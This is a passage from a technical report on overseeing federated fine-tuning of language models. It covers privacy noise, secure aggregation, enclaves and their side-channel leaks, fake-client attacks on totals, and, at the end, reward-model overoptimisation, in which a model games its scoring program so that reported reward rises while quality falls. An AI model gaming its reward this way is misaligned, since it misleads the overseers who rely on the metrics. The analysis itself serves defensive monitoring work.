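and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With δ at zero, ε caps how far a published result can shift anyone's odds. An observer who thinks it equally likely that the model refused or answered Alice's message can become at most 75% sure if ε is ln 3, since the odds can grow by a factor of 3 at most. If ε is 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the observer could become almost certain.

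The procedure has to add enough noise to cover the most that one person can change the total, which is called the **sensitivity**. Each message adds 1 to the refusal total if it was refused and 0 otherwise, so a patient with one message can change the total by at most 1. Metrics without a built-in limit have to be clipped. For example, a reply's validation loss has a sensitivity of 10 if it is clipped to the range 0–10. The standard Laplace mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × sensitivity / ε. At ε = 1, the noise in the refusal total has a standard deviation of 1.4, or 0.07 percentage points on 2,000 messages from the five hospitals. If a patient could have up to five messages in the sample, the total would need five times as much noise.

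The hospitals also have to decide whether the guarantee covers individual patients or whole hospitals. If it covers whole hospitals, one client could change the total by 400, and the noise would have a standard deviation of 566 refusals, or 28 percentage points on a rate of about 5%. So with five clients, differential privacy can protect patients, but protecting a whole hospital would add too much noise for the rate to be useful.

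Each further release adds to the privacy loss. Under the simplest accounting, releasing four metrics over 12 rounds, at ε = 1 per metric per round, adds up to ε = 48 for a patient whose messages are in every sample.

### Where to add the noise

Under local noise, each client adds the full amount of noise to its own value before sending it. Under central noise, one party collects the true values and adds noise once, to the total. Distributed noise is a compromise in which each client adds a small share of noise, and the shares together match the central amount. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in a refusal total at ε = 1 and a sensitivity of 1.

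| Noise | Five hospitals | One million phones | Who can see the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3.2 | 1,414 | Only the client |
| Central | 1.4 | 1.4 | The party that adds the noise |
| Distributed | About 1.4 | About 1.4 | Only the client, provided that secure aggregation hides each report |

Adding noise on each client requires the least trust, but the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of clients. If 300 phones in a million report a refusal in some rare category, noise of 1,414 is too large to detect them. With five hospitals, the error is only about 2.2 times the noise from one.

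Distributed noise keeps the error low but relies on every client to add its share. If one of the five hospitals leaves its share out, the standard deviation of the total noise falls from 1.41 to 1.26, and patients at all five get less protection. Each share is too small to protect anyone on its own, so the clients also need secure aggregation.

Local noise made it hard for Google to find new words that people type on Gboard. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that the older method, in which each device added noise to its own report, took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users. It guaranteed only ε = 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual reports. Its replacement adds noise centrally, inside protected hardware, and guarantees ε = ln 3 per device per week. It found 3,600 missing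 Indonesian words in two days. Unlike the local guarantee, the stronger one depends on that hardware working as intended.

### Google's enclave system

The protected hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot access. It can also prove to outsiders which program it is running, which is called attestation. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe the full system in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. If phones used the system to report refusals by an on-device assistant, one collection would run as follows.

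1. The phone reduces its data to the small message that the task needs, such as one refusal and its category.
2. It fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in enclaves. The phone checks that a public log contains both the key service's software and the access policy for this task. The policy names the programs that may process the upload, fixes their ε and δ, and limits how many times they may use it.
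3. The phone encrypts the message, tags it with the policy and uploads it to temporary storage. It can then go offline.
4. Later, a processing program in another enclave asks for the decryption key. The key service releases it only if the attestation matches the policy.
5. Several enclaves clip the contributions and add up their part of the data. One more enclave merges the partial totals and adds the noise.
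6. The key service records that the programs have used these uploads, and only then does it allow the noisy total out. Google's analysts see nothing earlier than this.

Without the record in step 6, an operator could run the same uploads through the program 100 times and average the results, which would cut the noise to a tenth of that in a single run. The key service keeps the record and the decryption keys in the same memory, so restarting the service to wipe the record would also erase the keys.

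The public log lets outsiders check the arrangement without Google's help. They can look up a policy, rebuild the programs it lists from their published source code, and compare the results with the log entries. Since every phone checks the same log, Google can't quietly show some phones a weaker policy.

Analysts often don't know where to set the clipping limits, because they can't look at the data. The system can choose the limits by setting aside a random part of the uploads and estimating the 83rd percentile of, for example, the number of categories each upload contributes to. Cheu and colleagues leave the limits out of the policy. Poor limits make the total less accurate, but they don't weaken privacy, because the noise scales with the limits.

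The system's privacy guarantee covers each upload rather than each person, so a phone that uploads every day gets a separate guarantee for each day. The hospitals would again face the problem described above, because a hospital that sent its 400 results in one upload would need enough noise to hide all 400. To avoid this, it would have to upload each patient's result separately. Cheu and colleagues plan to let uploads carry an encrypted identifier so that the system can regroup them by person and period.

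The most useful feature for overseeing a model may be that the enclaves can process each upload before adding up the results. Google has used Gemma, a small open language model with 4 billion weights, to sort transcripts from the Pixel phones' Recorder app by topic inside the enclave, one upload at a time. A coordinator could use the same feature to run one refusal classifier on every hospital's drafts, which would settle most of the disagreement over what counts as a refusal. But the drafts would have to leave the hospital, though only in encrypted form.

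*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having phones upload encrypted training data, which a published Python program uses to train the model in the enclaves. Such a program could also compute the validation loss in place of the clients. Google has so far trained only models of up to 10 million weights this way, and the clinical models that Li and colleagues tuned are 800 times larger. But evaluation needs far less computing than training, and the Recorder example suggests that enclaves can already handle it for models of moderate size.

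The enclaves' reliability is less certain than the word "provably" in both titles implies. Cheu and colleagues assume that the hardware manufacturer doesn't collude with Google, and acknowledge that information can leak through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted message. Bell-Clark and colleagues, who also work at Google, built such an attack. An insider surrounds one person's upload with fake uploads with known contents, then watches the traffic between enclaves. In an early version, the enclave's message was 190 bytes if the person's entry matched one of the fakes and 217 bytes if it was new. Random padding now hides the difference. They also designed a defence against leaks through memory use, but list four other channels, including the timing of messages, as open research problems.

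### One message per client

In May 2026 Google announced a design that doesn't depend on the enclave alone for secrecy. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe an encryption scheme in which adding up the encrypted values also adds up their keys. In a toy example, the three hospitals add secret keys of 311, 640 and 905 to their counts and send 331, 675 and 917. Wrapping around at 1,000, the sent values add up to 923 and the keys to 856. Someone who knows only the total of the keys can subtract it to find the total of 67 refusals, but can't decrypt any one hospital's count.

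In the real protocol, a small committee of clients holds the hints needed to decrypt the total, which already includes the noise for differential privacy when it is decrypted. Every other client sends only one message. The server's part runs in an enclave, so clients can check that it runs the published code. If an attacker breaks into the enclave, the individual values there remain encrypted.

The committee is the difficult part of these protocols. Gascón and Raykova also worked on Willow, a 2025 protocol that asks ordinary clients for one message. *OPA* (2024), a rival design, criticises Willow for keeping a fixed committee whose members have to communicate more than once. Clients in OPA communicate only once per round, even if they serve on the committee. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) report that the committee's total work in both protocols grows in proportion to the number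 of clients. Their *WillowFold* replaces most of the checking with a short proof, which is under 60 kilobytes for 8 million clients and takes less than a second to verify. These protocols are still changing, and Hafezi and colleagues also found and closed a gap in Willow's security proof.

Google plans to use its one-message design for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps apps warn people about unwanted content. SafetyCore's classifiers run on the phone, and Google's engineers want to measure their accuracy without seeing the content they flag. The main metric is the true-positive rate, the share of unwanted items that a classifier catches. Engineers can calculate it from only the total numbers of catches and misses across all phones. If phones report 9,000 catches and 1,000 misses in total, the rate is 90%.

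A phone can easily count how often its classifier raised an alert, but determining which alerts were right and which items the classifier missed requires other evidence. Gascón and Raykova mention only "metadata indicative of the effectiveness of its tools". Oversight of fine-tuning has the same problem, because secure collection doesn't improve a weak proxy.

### What each design requires

Meta also uses enclaves. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2025) describes its analytics system. In Meta's separate Papaya system for training, phones compute their updates independently and enclaves combine them. Cheu and colleagues call the differences between Papaya and Google's enclave system subtle. The systems differ in which programs the servers can run, how the servers schedule them and how outsiders verify the privacy guarantee. They are similar enough to share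 a row in the table.

| Design | What clients have to trust | If a client goes offline | What it can compute | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise | Their own software | Only its own report is missing | Anything the client can compute | One noisy value per client |
| Pairwise masks | That any clients colluding with the coordinator hold too few pieces to restore another client's secrets | Others help remove its masks; too many losses end the round | Sums | The exact total, or a noisy one if clients add shares of noise |
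| Enclaves | The hardware, its manufacturer and the published code | No effect after the upload | Google's version: sums by category, after separate work on each upload | Noisy totals |
| One message with a committee | Enough committee members, with the enclave as a second barrier | No effect after the message, except for committee members | Sums | Noisy totals |

Dropout makes metrics less accurate as well as harder to collect. When Daly, Xiao and colleagues trained a Japanese keyboard model on their older system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point over 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but couldn't finish it. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to take part, so a metric collected this way would mostly describe phones that spend a lot of time plugged in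 and on Wi-Fi. The enclave system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days because each phone had so little to do.

### Proof in one direction only

In all of these designs, the coordinator has to trust the clients' numbers. A phone using Google's system can verify which program will process its upload, with which ε, and how many times. The server gets no comparable evidence about the phone, so it can confirm that it added up the uploads correctly but not that the refusals they report happened.

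Masks don't prevent false counts either. If hospital B sends 5 instead of 35, its masks still cancel, and the coordinator computes a refusal rate of 3.1% instead of 5.6%. Secrecy makes this safer for B, because nobody can single out its number and question it. *SAFELearning* (2021) makes the same point about model updates, which an attacker can fill with any erroneous values when secure aggregation hides each client's model.

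Cheu and colleagues state that their key service "does not preclude attacks that inject Sybil inputs", meaning uploads from fake participants. Their concern is privacy. In their example, if Google's servers mixed Alice's upload with 99 fakes, 82 of which contributed to one category and 17 to two, the 83rd percentile of the number of categories would equal Alice's number. The system therefore adds noise to that estimate as well. Differential privacy in general protects Alice even when everyone else in the data is fake.

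Hiding individual reports doesn't protect the coordinator from wrong totals. Clipping stops a fake phone from reporting 10,000 refusals, but anyone who controls many fake phones can have each phone report one refusal. If 500 of 10,000 real phones report a refusal and 1,000 fake phones do the same, the rate rises from 5% to 13.6%. The noise stays just as small, so the false rate looks as precise as a true one.

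Clients can also prove to the server which code produced an update. Intel's OpenFL, as Daly and colleagues describe it, does this with enclaves on the clients' machines. A client can still run genuine code on invented data, so the coordinator would need further evidence about the inputs.

### Choosing a design

With a few institutions, the choice of method depends mainly on what they want to keep secret. If the five hospitals only need to protect their patients, local noise is a strong option, despite its poor reputation in large systems. Each hospital already holds its patients' messages, so patients don't have to trust anyone new. At ε = 1, with one message per patient, the noise in a hospital's refusal rate is 0.35 percentage points, well below the sampling error of 1.1 points on 400 messages. The coordinator can also see each hospital's rate and ask about any that differs from the rest.

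If the hospitals want to hide their own results from the coordinator, they need secure aggregation, with each hospital adding a share of the noise that protects patients. This takes less work when the group is stable. *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) notes that a fixed set of users can keep the same keys from round to round, so the committee has to help only once. But a total over five hospitals conceals much less than a total over a million phones, particularly if some of the hospitals share their figures. The coordinator also can't trace a bad total to one hospital. Enclaves make sense for hospitals when the coordinator wants a common program to evaluate the drafts themselves, and when the hospitals' lawyers accept that encrypted patient messages will leave the hospitals.

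Millions of phones need a different method, because local noise hides rare events and phones can't stay online for a protocol with five exchanges. For plain totals, such as refusals by category, the one-message protocol offers the most protection because an attacker would have to defeat both the encryption and the enclave. A coordinator that wants a language model to read each report before counting it needs the enclave system and has to rely more on the hardware. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that the data already sit on separate devices, so the natural unit of protection in either case is the user.

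Fake participants are a greater danger in a service with millions of phones than in a group of hospitals. The coordinator of five hospitals has a contract with each and knows how many reports to expect. The phone-based service needs some way to limit who can join and how often each phone can report.

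## How much privacy noise and averaging conceal

A coordinator that receives only noisy totals needs to know how large a change must be to show up in them. Suppose a phone maker fine-tunes an on-device assistant, and in each round a new group of 1,000 phones, called a cohort, tests the shared model on requests it should refuse. The phones' refusal rates have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The privacy guarantee covers each phone's whole report, which can change the total of the 1,000 rates by at most 1. Then a faulty training round lowers the mean to 0.85.

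### Detecting a five-point fall

The mean varies between rounds even without privacy noise, because each cohort contains different phones. This sampling error is 0.10 / √1,000, or 0.0032. Central Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.41 in the total, which is 0.0014 in the mean. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so one round's mean has a standard error of 0.0035. The difference between two rounds has a standard error of 0.0049, about a tenth of the five-point fall.

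Each phone adds local noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 to its own rate, which is 14 times the spread in rates among phones. Averaging over 1,000 phones reduces the noise's standard deviation only to 0.045.

| | Central noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error in one round's mean | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Privacy noise in one round's mean | 0.0014 | 0.0447 |
| Standard error of the difference between two rounds | 0.0049 | 0.0634 |
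| Five-point fall, in standard errors | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Phones per round for the fall to equal 3 standard errors | About 160 | About 14,500 |

Even with 14,500 phones, a coordinator that investigates whenever the mean drops by more than 3 standard errors would catch a true fall of exactly that size only half the time. Catching the same fall 90% of the time would take about 29,500 phones with local noise. With 1,000 phones, the coordinator would catch it about 1% of the time.

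Few phones report rates below 0.5, so phones could clip their rates to the narrower range of 0.5–1. One phone could then change the total by at most 0.5, which would halve the noise, and about 3,700 phones would be enough for 3 standard errors. But a phone whose rate fell to 0.10 would count as 0.5.

### One privacy budget for 50 rounds

These figures cover one metric in two rounds. A coordinator that collects four metrics over 50 rounds makes 200 releases, and a phone that can take part in every round needs protection across all 200 releases.

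Adding up the ε values exaggerates the privacy loss over so many releases. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a measure that suits repeated releases better, called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). A procedure M satisfies it with parameter ρ if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one client's data,

D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα for every α > 1

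where D_α is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Roughly, the logarithm of the factor by which a result shifts an observer's odds about a client behaves like a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The ρ values of successive releases add up. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ costs

ρ = sensitivity² / (2σ²)

If the phone maker sets a privacy budget of ρ = 0.5 for all 200 releases, each gets 0.0025, so σ is 14.1 in the total and 0.014 in the mean. The difference between two rounds now has a standard error of 0.0205, and the five-point fall is 2.4 standard errors. An alarm at 3 standard errors would miss it about 70% of the time. With local noise and the same budget, the fall would be less than a tenth of a standard error.

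A total ρ of 0.5 is also a weaker guarantee than it may appear. Bun and Steinke show that any procedure with ε = 1 satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.5, but the reverse isn't true. Their conversion formula, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives an ε of about 5.8 if δ is one in a million. The new accounting still helps a great deal, because dividing an ε of 5.8 equally among 200 Laplace releases would leave the fall at 0.7 standard errors.

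Part of that improvement comes from the type of noise. According to *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2025), the zCDP privacy loss from Laplace noise is exactly ε + e^(−ε) − 1. At a loss of 0.0025 per release, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 19.8 if it is Laplace and 14.1 if it is Gaussian. With Laplace noise, the fall would be 1.8 standard errors instead of 2.4.

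The privacy budget for monitoring also comes on top of the one for training. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports ρ between 0.25 and 1.86 for next-word models on Google's keyboard. Adding 0.5 for metrics would triple the lowest of these. Even careful accounts can be incomplete, since these figures leave out the privacy loss from a "modest amount" of preliminary tuning.

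### When the same phones report every round

The coordinator could instead ask the same 1,000 phones to report every round, so that differences between phones cancel out of the comparison. If every phone's rate fell by exactly 5 points, privacy noise would be the only source of error, and with central noise at ε = 1 per release the fall would be 25 standard errors. If the changes varied across phones with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average fall would still be about 20 standard errors.

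But those phones would take part in all 200 releases. At ε = 1 each, the privacy losses add up to ε = 200, which guarantees almost no privacy. With local noise, anyone who could link one phone's 50 reports of the same metric could average them and cut the noise from 1.41 to 0.2. Keeping the total at ρ = 0.5 brings the noise back to its previous level, and even a uniform fall is then only 2.5 standard errors. Measuring a fixed group also can't reveal a problem that affects only phones outside it.

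Limiting how often each phone reports works much better. If every phone reports in only one of the 50 rounds, it takes part in four releases instead of 200. Each release can then use ρ = 0.125, so the σ of the noise in the total drops to 2 and the five-point fall becomes 9.4 standard errors. This requires 50,000 phones, and the coordinator has to enforce the limit. Xu and colleagues used a timer that made each phone wait between 48 and 144 hours before it could train again. Across their next-word models, the maximum number of times a phone took part in training ranged from two to eight. For one US English model with a 48-hour timer, the maximum was seven and ρ was 1.31. For a later version with a 144-hour timer and about half as many rounds, the maximum was two and ρ was 0.25.

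### Ten failing phones in an average of 1,000

A five-point fall spread across all phones is easier to detect than a large fall on a few. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 phones in a round report 0.10 instead of 0.90, perhaps because a local adapter has broken the model's refusals on them. The mean falls by 10 × 0.8 / 1,000, or 0.008. That is only 1.6 standard errors with central noise at ε = 1, and 0.4 under the 200-release budget. In the first case, averaging hides these phones more than the noise does, since removing the noise entirely would raise the 1.6 only to 1.8.

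A count of phones with rates below 0.5 reveals them far more clearly, because ordinary variation between 0.8 and 1.0 doesn't affect the count. If honest phones never fall below 0.5, the count rises from 0 to 10. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 in each round and 2 in the difference between rounds, so the rise is 5 standard errors.

The advantage depends on how rarely honest phones cross the threshold. If four in 1,000 normally do, their number also varies by chance, and the rise drops to 2.9 standard errors. If 50 do, it drops to 1.0, which is worse than the mean. Small test sets alone can push honest phones across the threshold. When the true refusal rate is 0.90 and each phone tests only five requests, about nine phones in 1,000 will refuse two or fewer by chance. With ten requests each, the expected number of phones with a measured rate below 0.5 is about 0.15 in 1,000. The coordinator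 therefore needs a pilot to set the threshold, and a minimum number of requests per phone.

A count can't reveal one failing phone, because one failure would raise it by only half a standard error. The privacy guarantee is meant to hide a phone's broken model along with everything else about the phone. It also extends to groups. Bun and Steinke prove that a release that limits one client's privacy loss to ρ limits the loss for a group of k clients to k²ρ. Under the 200-release budget, a release with a limit of 0.0025 for one phone has a limit of 0.25 for ten, so it protects the ten phones fairly well too. If all ten failed, the count in a single release would rise by 0.7 standard deviations of the noise.

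### Bands and quantiles

A single threshold requires the coordinator to guess where trouble will appear. A histogram requires less guesswork because the coordinator divides the possible refusal rates into bands and collects a noisy count of the phones in each. Changing one phone's rate can lower one band's count by 1 and raise another's by 1, so the histogram uses twice as much ρ as a single count at the same noise level, regardless of the number of bands.

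Using too many bands still causes problems, because their noise adds up when the coordinator combines them. Counting the phones below 0.5 with five narrow bands gives 2.2 times as much noise as counting them with one wide band. In this example, one band below 0.5 and several narrower bands above it would be sensible.

Histograms also provide quantiles, such as the rate that 5% of phones fall below. The quantile has to be low enough to detect the failing phones. Ten failing phones in 1,000 hardly move the median or the 5th percentile, but they pull the 0.5th percentile, roughly the fifth-lowest phone, down to 0.10. Noise of 1.41 in the count shifts that position by one or two phones, while noise of 14 would make the 0.5th percentile meaningless.

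*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta collects quantiles. Meta first searched for a quantile over typically 8 to 12 rounds, measuring the share of values below a cut-off that it adjusted between rounds. It now collects histograms at several levels of detail in one pass, so the count in any range can be found by adding a few bands. For network response times from nearly 100 million Android phones, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the estimated 90th percentile was within a few percent of the true value once about a quarter of the phones had reported. Missing reports caused more error than privacy noise did.

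In the same tests, central noise left the histograms almost indistinguishable from those without noise. Local noise gave an error of about 0.02 in the response-time histogram, measured as the total share of values in the wrong bands. That may be acceptable for many purposes, but it could conceal a problem that affects 1% of phones, even in a population this large.

Meta's system also removes any band whose noisy count falls below a minimum that the analyst sets. With a minimum of 20, it would remove the band containing the ten failing phones. Srinivas and colleagues describe this suppression as essential to differential privacy when the categories aren't known in advance. Fixed bands between 0 and 1 don't need it, so a coordinator that wants to find small groups should publish the bands beforehand and keep the small counts.

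### Experiments on noisy evaluation

The power figures above are calculated for an assumed spread of rates. The closest published experiments are about choosing training settings, where a coordinator compares several models using noisy scores from clients. Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, trained image and next-word models with different settings on four datasets. They then picked the setting with the best reported accuracy and checked how well it worked across all evaluation clients.

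Without privacy noise, about 100 clients were enough to choose a setting nearly as well as with every client. At ε = 1 and with fewer than 1% of clients reporting, the choice was about as good as a random one, because all the settings share one privacy budget. For example, one dataset had 10,000 evaluation clients. If 1% of them (100 clients) report, dividing ε = 1 among 16 settings gives each accuracy score noise with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, far more than the difference between most good settings.

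More sophisticated search methods did worse, even with a loose total privacy budget of ε = 100 and 1% of clients. On every dataset, the method that performed best without noise performed worst with it. The sophisticated methods rely on many quick, rough evaluations, so each evaluation gets a smaller share of the privacy budget. A monitoring plan that collects many metrics frequently has the same weakness.

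Kuo and colleagues also tested what happens when clients with better results are more likely to report. On one ten-class image dataset, the chosen model's error reached 90%, the same as guessing. Some settings worked perfectly for a few clients and badly for almost all the others. A coordinator should therefore select its cohorts at random before seeing any results.

Later work supports collecting counts rather than averages. In *DP-HYPE* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025), each client tests 100 combinations of settings and votes for its best five, and the coordinator receives noisy vote totals. The paper compares this with a version in which clients send their accuracies for those five instead of votes. With 100 clients whose data differed, the accuracy version chose clearly worse settings at ε = 3 and below. Both versions need the same noise because both allow values up to 1, but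 a client that sends an accuracy of 0.6 instead of a vote of 1 contributes a weaker signal.

Liebenow and colleagues also compared their voting method with an older one that uses local noise, after correcting the older method's privacy accounting. With 250 clients at ε = 0.5, the older method's choice reached only 44.1% accuracy on handwritten digits, while voting kept its high accuracy. The methods differ in other ways too, so the noise may not explain the whole gap. In another test, the researchers split the clients into groups and had each group evaluate a single combination. With only two or three clients per combination, the choice was no better than guessing, even without privacy noise. A coordinator who breaks refusal rates down by region, language and phone model could end up with groups just as small.

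### What each improvement costs

The table applies each available choice to the five-point fall. Every row uses Gaussian noise added centrally and keeps each phone's total privacy budget at ρ = 0.5 over 50 rounds. Unless a row states otherwise, 1,000 phones report four metrics in each measured round, and the two cohorts being compared have no phones in common.

| Design | Releases per phone | Five-point fall, in standard errors | Main cost |
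|---|---|---|---|
| A phone may report every round | 200 | 2.4 | Weak detection |
| One metric instead of four | 50 | 4.6 | No information on the other three |
| Measure every fifth round | 40 | 5.0 | Up to four rounds' delay |
| Each phone reports in at most four rounds | 16 | 6.9 | At least 12,500 phones |
| Each phone reports in one round | 4 | 9.4 | At least 50,000 phones |
| Pool 5,000 phones over five rounds | 40 | 18.6 | Up to four rounds' delay; at least 5,000 phones |

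**Fewer metrics** save privacy but leave the rest harder to interpret, as a reward does without its KL divergence.

**Longer windows** offer the largest gain in the table. The last row releases one set of totals every five rounds, and each phone reports once per window. Pooling rounds also makes it harder to tell when a change happened. If the model deteriorates only in the fifth round, the window's mean falls by 1 point instead of 5. That is still 3.7 standard errors here, but a smaller fall could stay hidden until the next window. Publishing partial results early can avoid the delay, but each release uses part of the privacy budget. Meta's enclaves, for example, release interim totals every few hours, all under one query's budget.

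**Fixing cohorts in advance** makes the limits on participation possible, but the coordinator then has to wait for particular phones. In the tests by Srinivas and colleagues, about 85% of the data arrived within 16 hours and 96% within 96 hours. Proceeding with 850 of 1,000 phones would only reduce the original ten standard errors to about nine. But phones that report late may differ from the others, and waiting four days every round could stall training. The coordinator also has to control when phones upload, because the enclave system of Cheu and colleagues protects each upload separately.

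Reporting a count beside each important mean uses up one more release. If each phone reports in only one round, adding a count of phones below 0.5 reduces the signal for the five-point fall from 9.4 to 9.1 standard errors, and the signal for the ten failing phones is 3.2 standard errors. If phones may report in every round, the signal for the fall drops from 2.4 to 2.2 standard errors, and the signal for the ten phones is only 0.4. Before adding counts, the coordinator should therefore limit how many rounds each phone reports in.

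## When every report is true and the model still gets worse

Noise can hide a decline, but even exact and honest metrics can improve while a model gets worse. If all five hospitals follow the reporting specification, test enough drafts and send the true results, training can still raise the reward by making the model produce more of whatever the hospitals' scoring programs overrate.

### What healthy training looks like

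In a healthy RLHF run, reward and KL divergence rise together, because the model can't improve without changing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The reward the model trained on eventually grew in proportion to the square root of KL. Together, these results imply that reward climbs fairly steadily from step to step, at least until it nears the top of its scale.

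Loss is less informative because, under the usual GRPO settings, it mostly duplicates the KL and so rises slowly. The validation loss on clinicians' replies should fall and then flatten in supervised tuning, but it may rise or fall in RLHF because drafts that score well may differ from what clinicians write. Refusal rates should stay roughly steady within each prompt category unless the training was meant to change them.

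A coordinator might see a hospital's reward gain rise from 0 to 0.10 over ten rounds while its KL divergence rises to 10 nats per draft and refusals stay at 5%. A model learning to exploit its scoring program can produce the same numbers.

### Measuring reward against quality

Detecting gaming requires a measure of quality that the model doesn't train on. Asking people to judge enough answers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and called its scores the gold reward. This model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a smaller model's score, the proxy reward, and checked the results with the gold reward.

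They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With d standing for the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It then falls, returning to its starting level at 4 times the KL at the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

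The table shows the reinforcement learning curve for illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4. The proxy reward is set equal to d to match its observed growth. Both rewards are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| KL, nats | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |

A hospital would report only the first two columns. Between 20 and 80 nats, the reward doubles while the quality gain shrinks by 38%. Neither reported column bends where the quality gain peaks.

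Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. The size of the model being trained had little effect on the KL at which gold scores peaked, which was almost the same for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged, so its effect on quality resembled stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds for the hospitals, a hospital that adds a penalty could report a higher proxy reward than another at the same KL, even though its model's drafts are no better.

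Part of the gap between reward and quality needs no exploitation at all. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent random error, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky errors, and the expected real gain is

reported gain × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, a reported gain of 0.10 corresponds to a real gain of 0.05. The report overstates the gain, but quality still rises as the reported gain rises. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so random error of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

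### Why one KL limit doesn't fit every client

The coordinator can't set one KL limit for every training method, because the KL at which quality peaks varies between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result. Later studies extended the curves to other kinds of training, and their results imply that the limit also depends on each client's data.

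Direct methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. The study measured quality by win rates, as judged by GPT-4. It also tried correcting for answer length during training, because length is easy to exploit. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. A hospital that has removed the bonus for long drafts therefore can't assume that its reward is now safe.

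Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed. The gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, the data become the limit and extra KL buys nothing. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, that point would come at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Multiplying the data by 500 raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%.

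Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal KL-penalised training, but they didn't train a model, so the 7.1 and 13.3 nats are unsuitable as alarm limits for reinforcement learning, which uses KL less efficiently. The results are more useful for comparing clients. A hospital with a few hundred clinician judgements has less room to optimise safely than one with hundreds of thousands, and a common limit could be too loose for the first and too tight for the second.

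High KL can also be harmless. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusted a reward model so that it no longer overrated unfamiliar answers. Training against the adjusted model worked without a KL penalty, whereas training against the original did much worse when the penalty was removed. If a hospital had fixed its reward model this way, an alarm based on KL would go off when nothing was wrong.

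Independent judgements of quality give an unambiguous warning, but it either comes late or requires many judgements. In the illustrative table, the gold reward drops by about 0.134 between 20 and 40 nats. If individual drafts' gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, people would have to score about 1,000 drafts at each point for the drop to equal 3 standard errors. If the coordinator waits until 80 nats, about 40 drafts at each point are enough, but by then much of the gain has been lost.

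Reward and accuracy can also rank methods in opposite orders without a dramatic failure. In one comparison on mathematics problems with different reward functions, Wang and colleagues found that their method gave clients' own models a higher average reward than the baseline (0.800 against 0.791) but slightly lower accuracy (64.6% against 64.9%). The accuracy gap is small enough to be due to chance. Still, a coordinator ranking the two methods by client-reported reward would have had no evidence for preferring the baseline, which scored higher on accuracy.

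### Extreme rewards at almost no KL

The results so far concern models that drift a long way. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a model can in principle earn an enormous reward while hardly drifting at all. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

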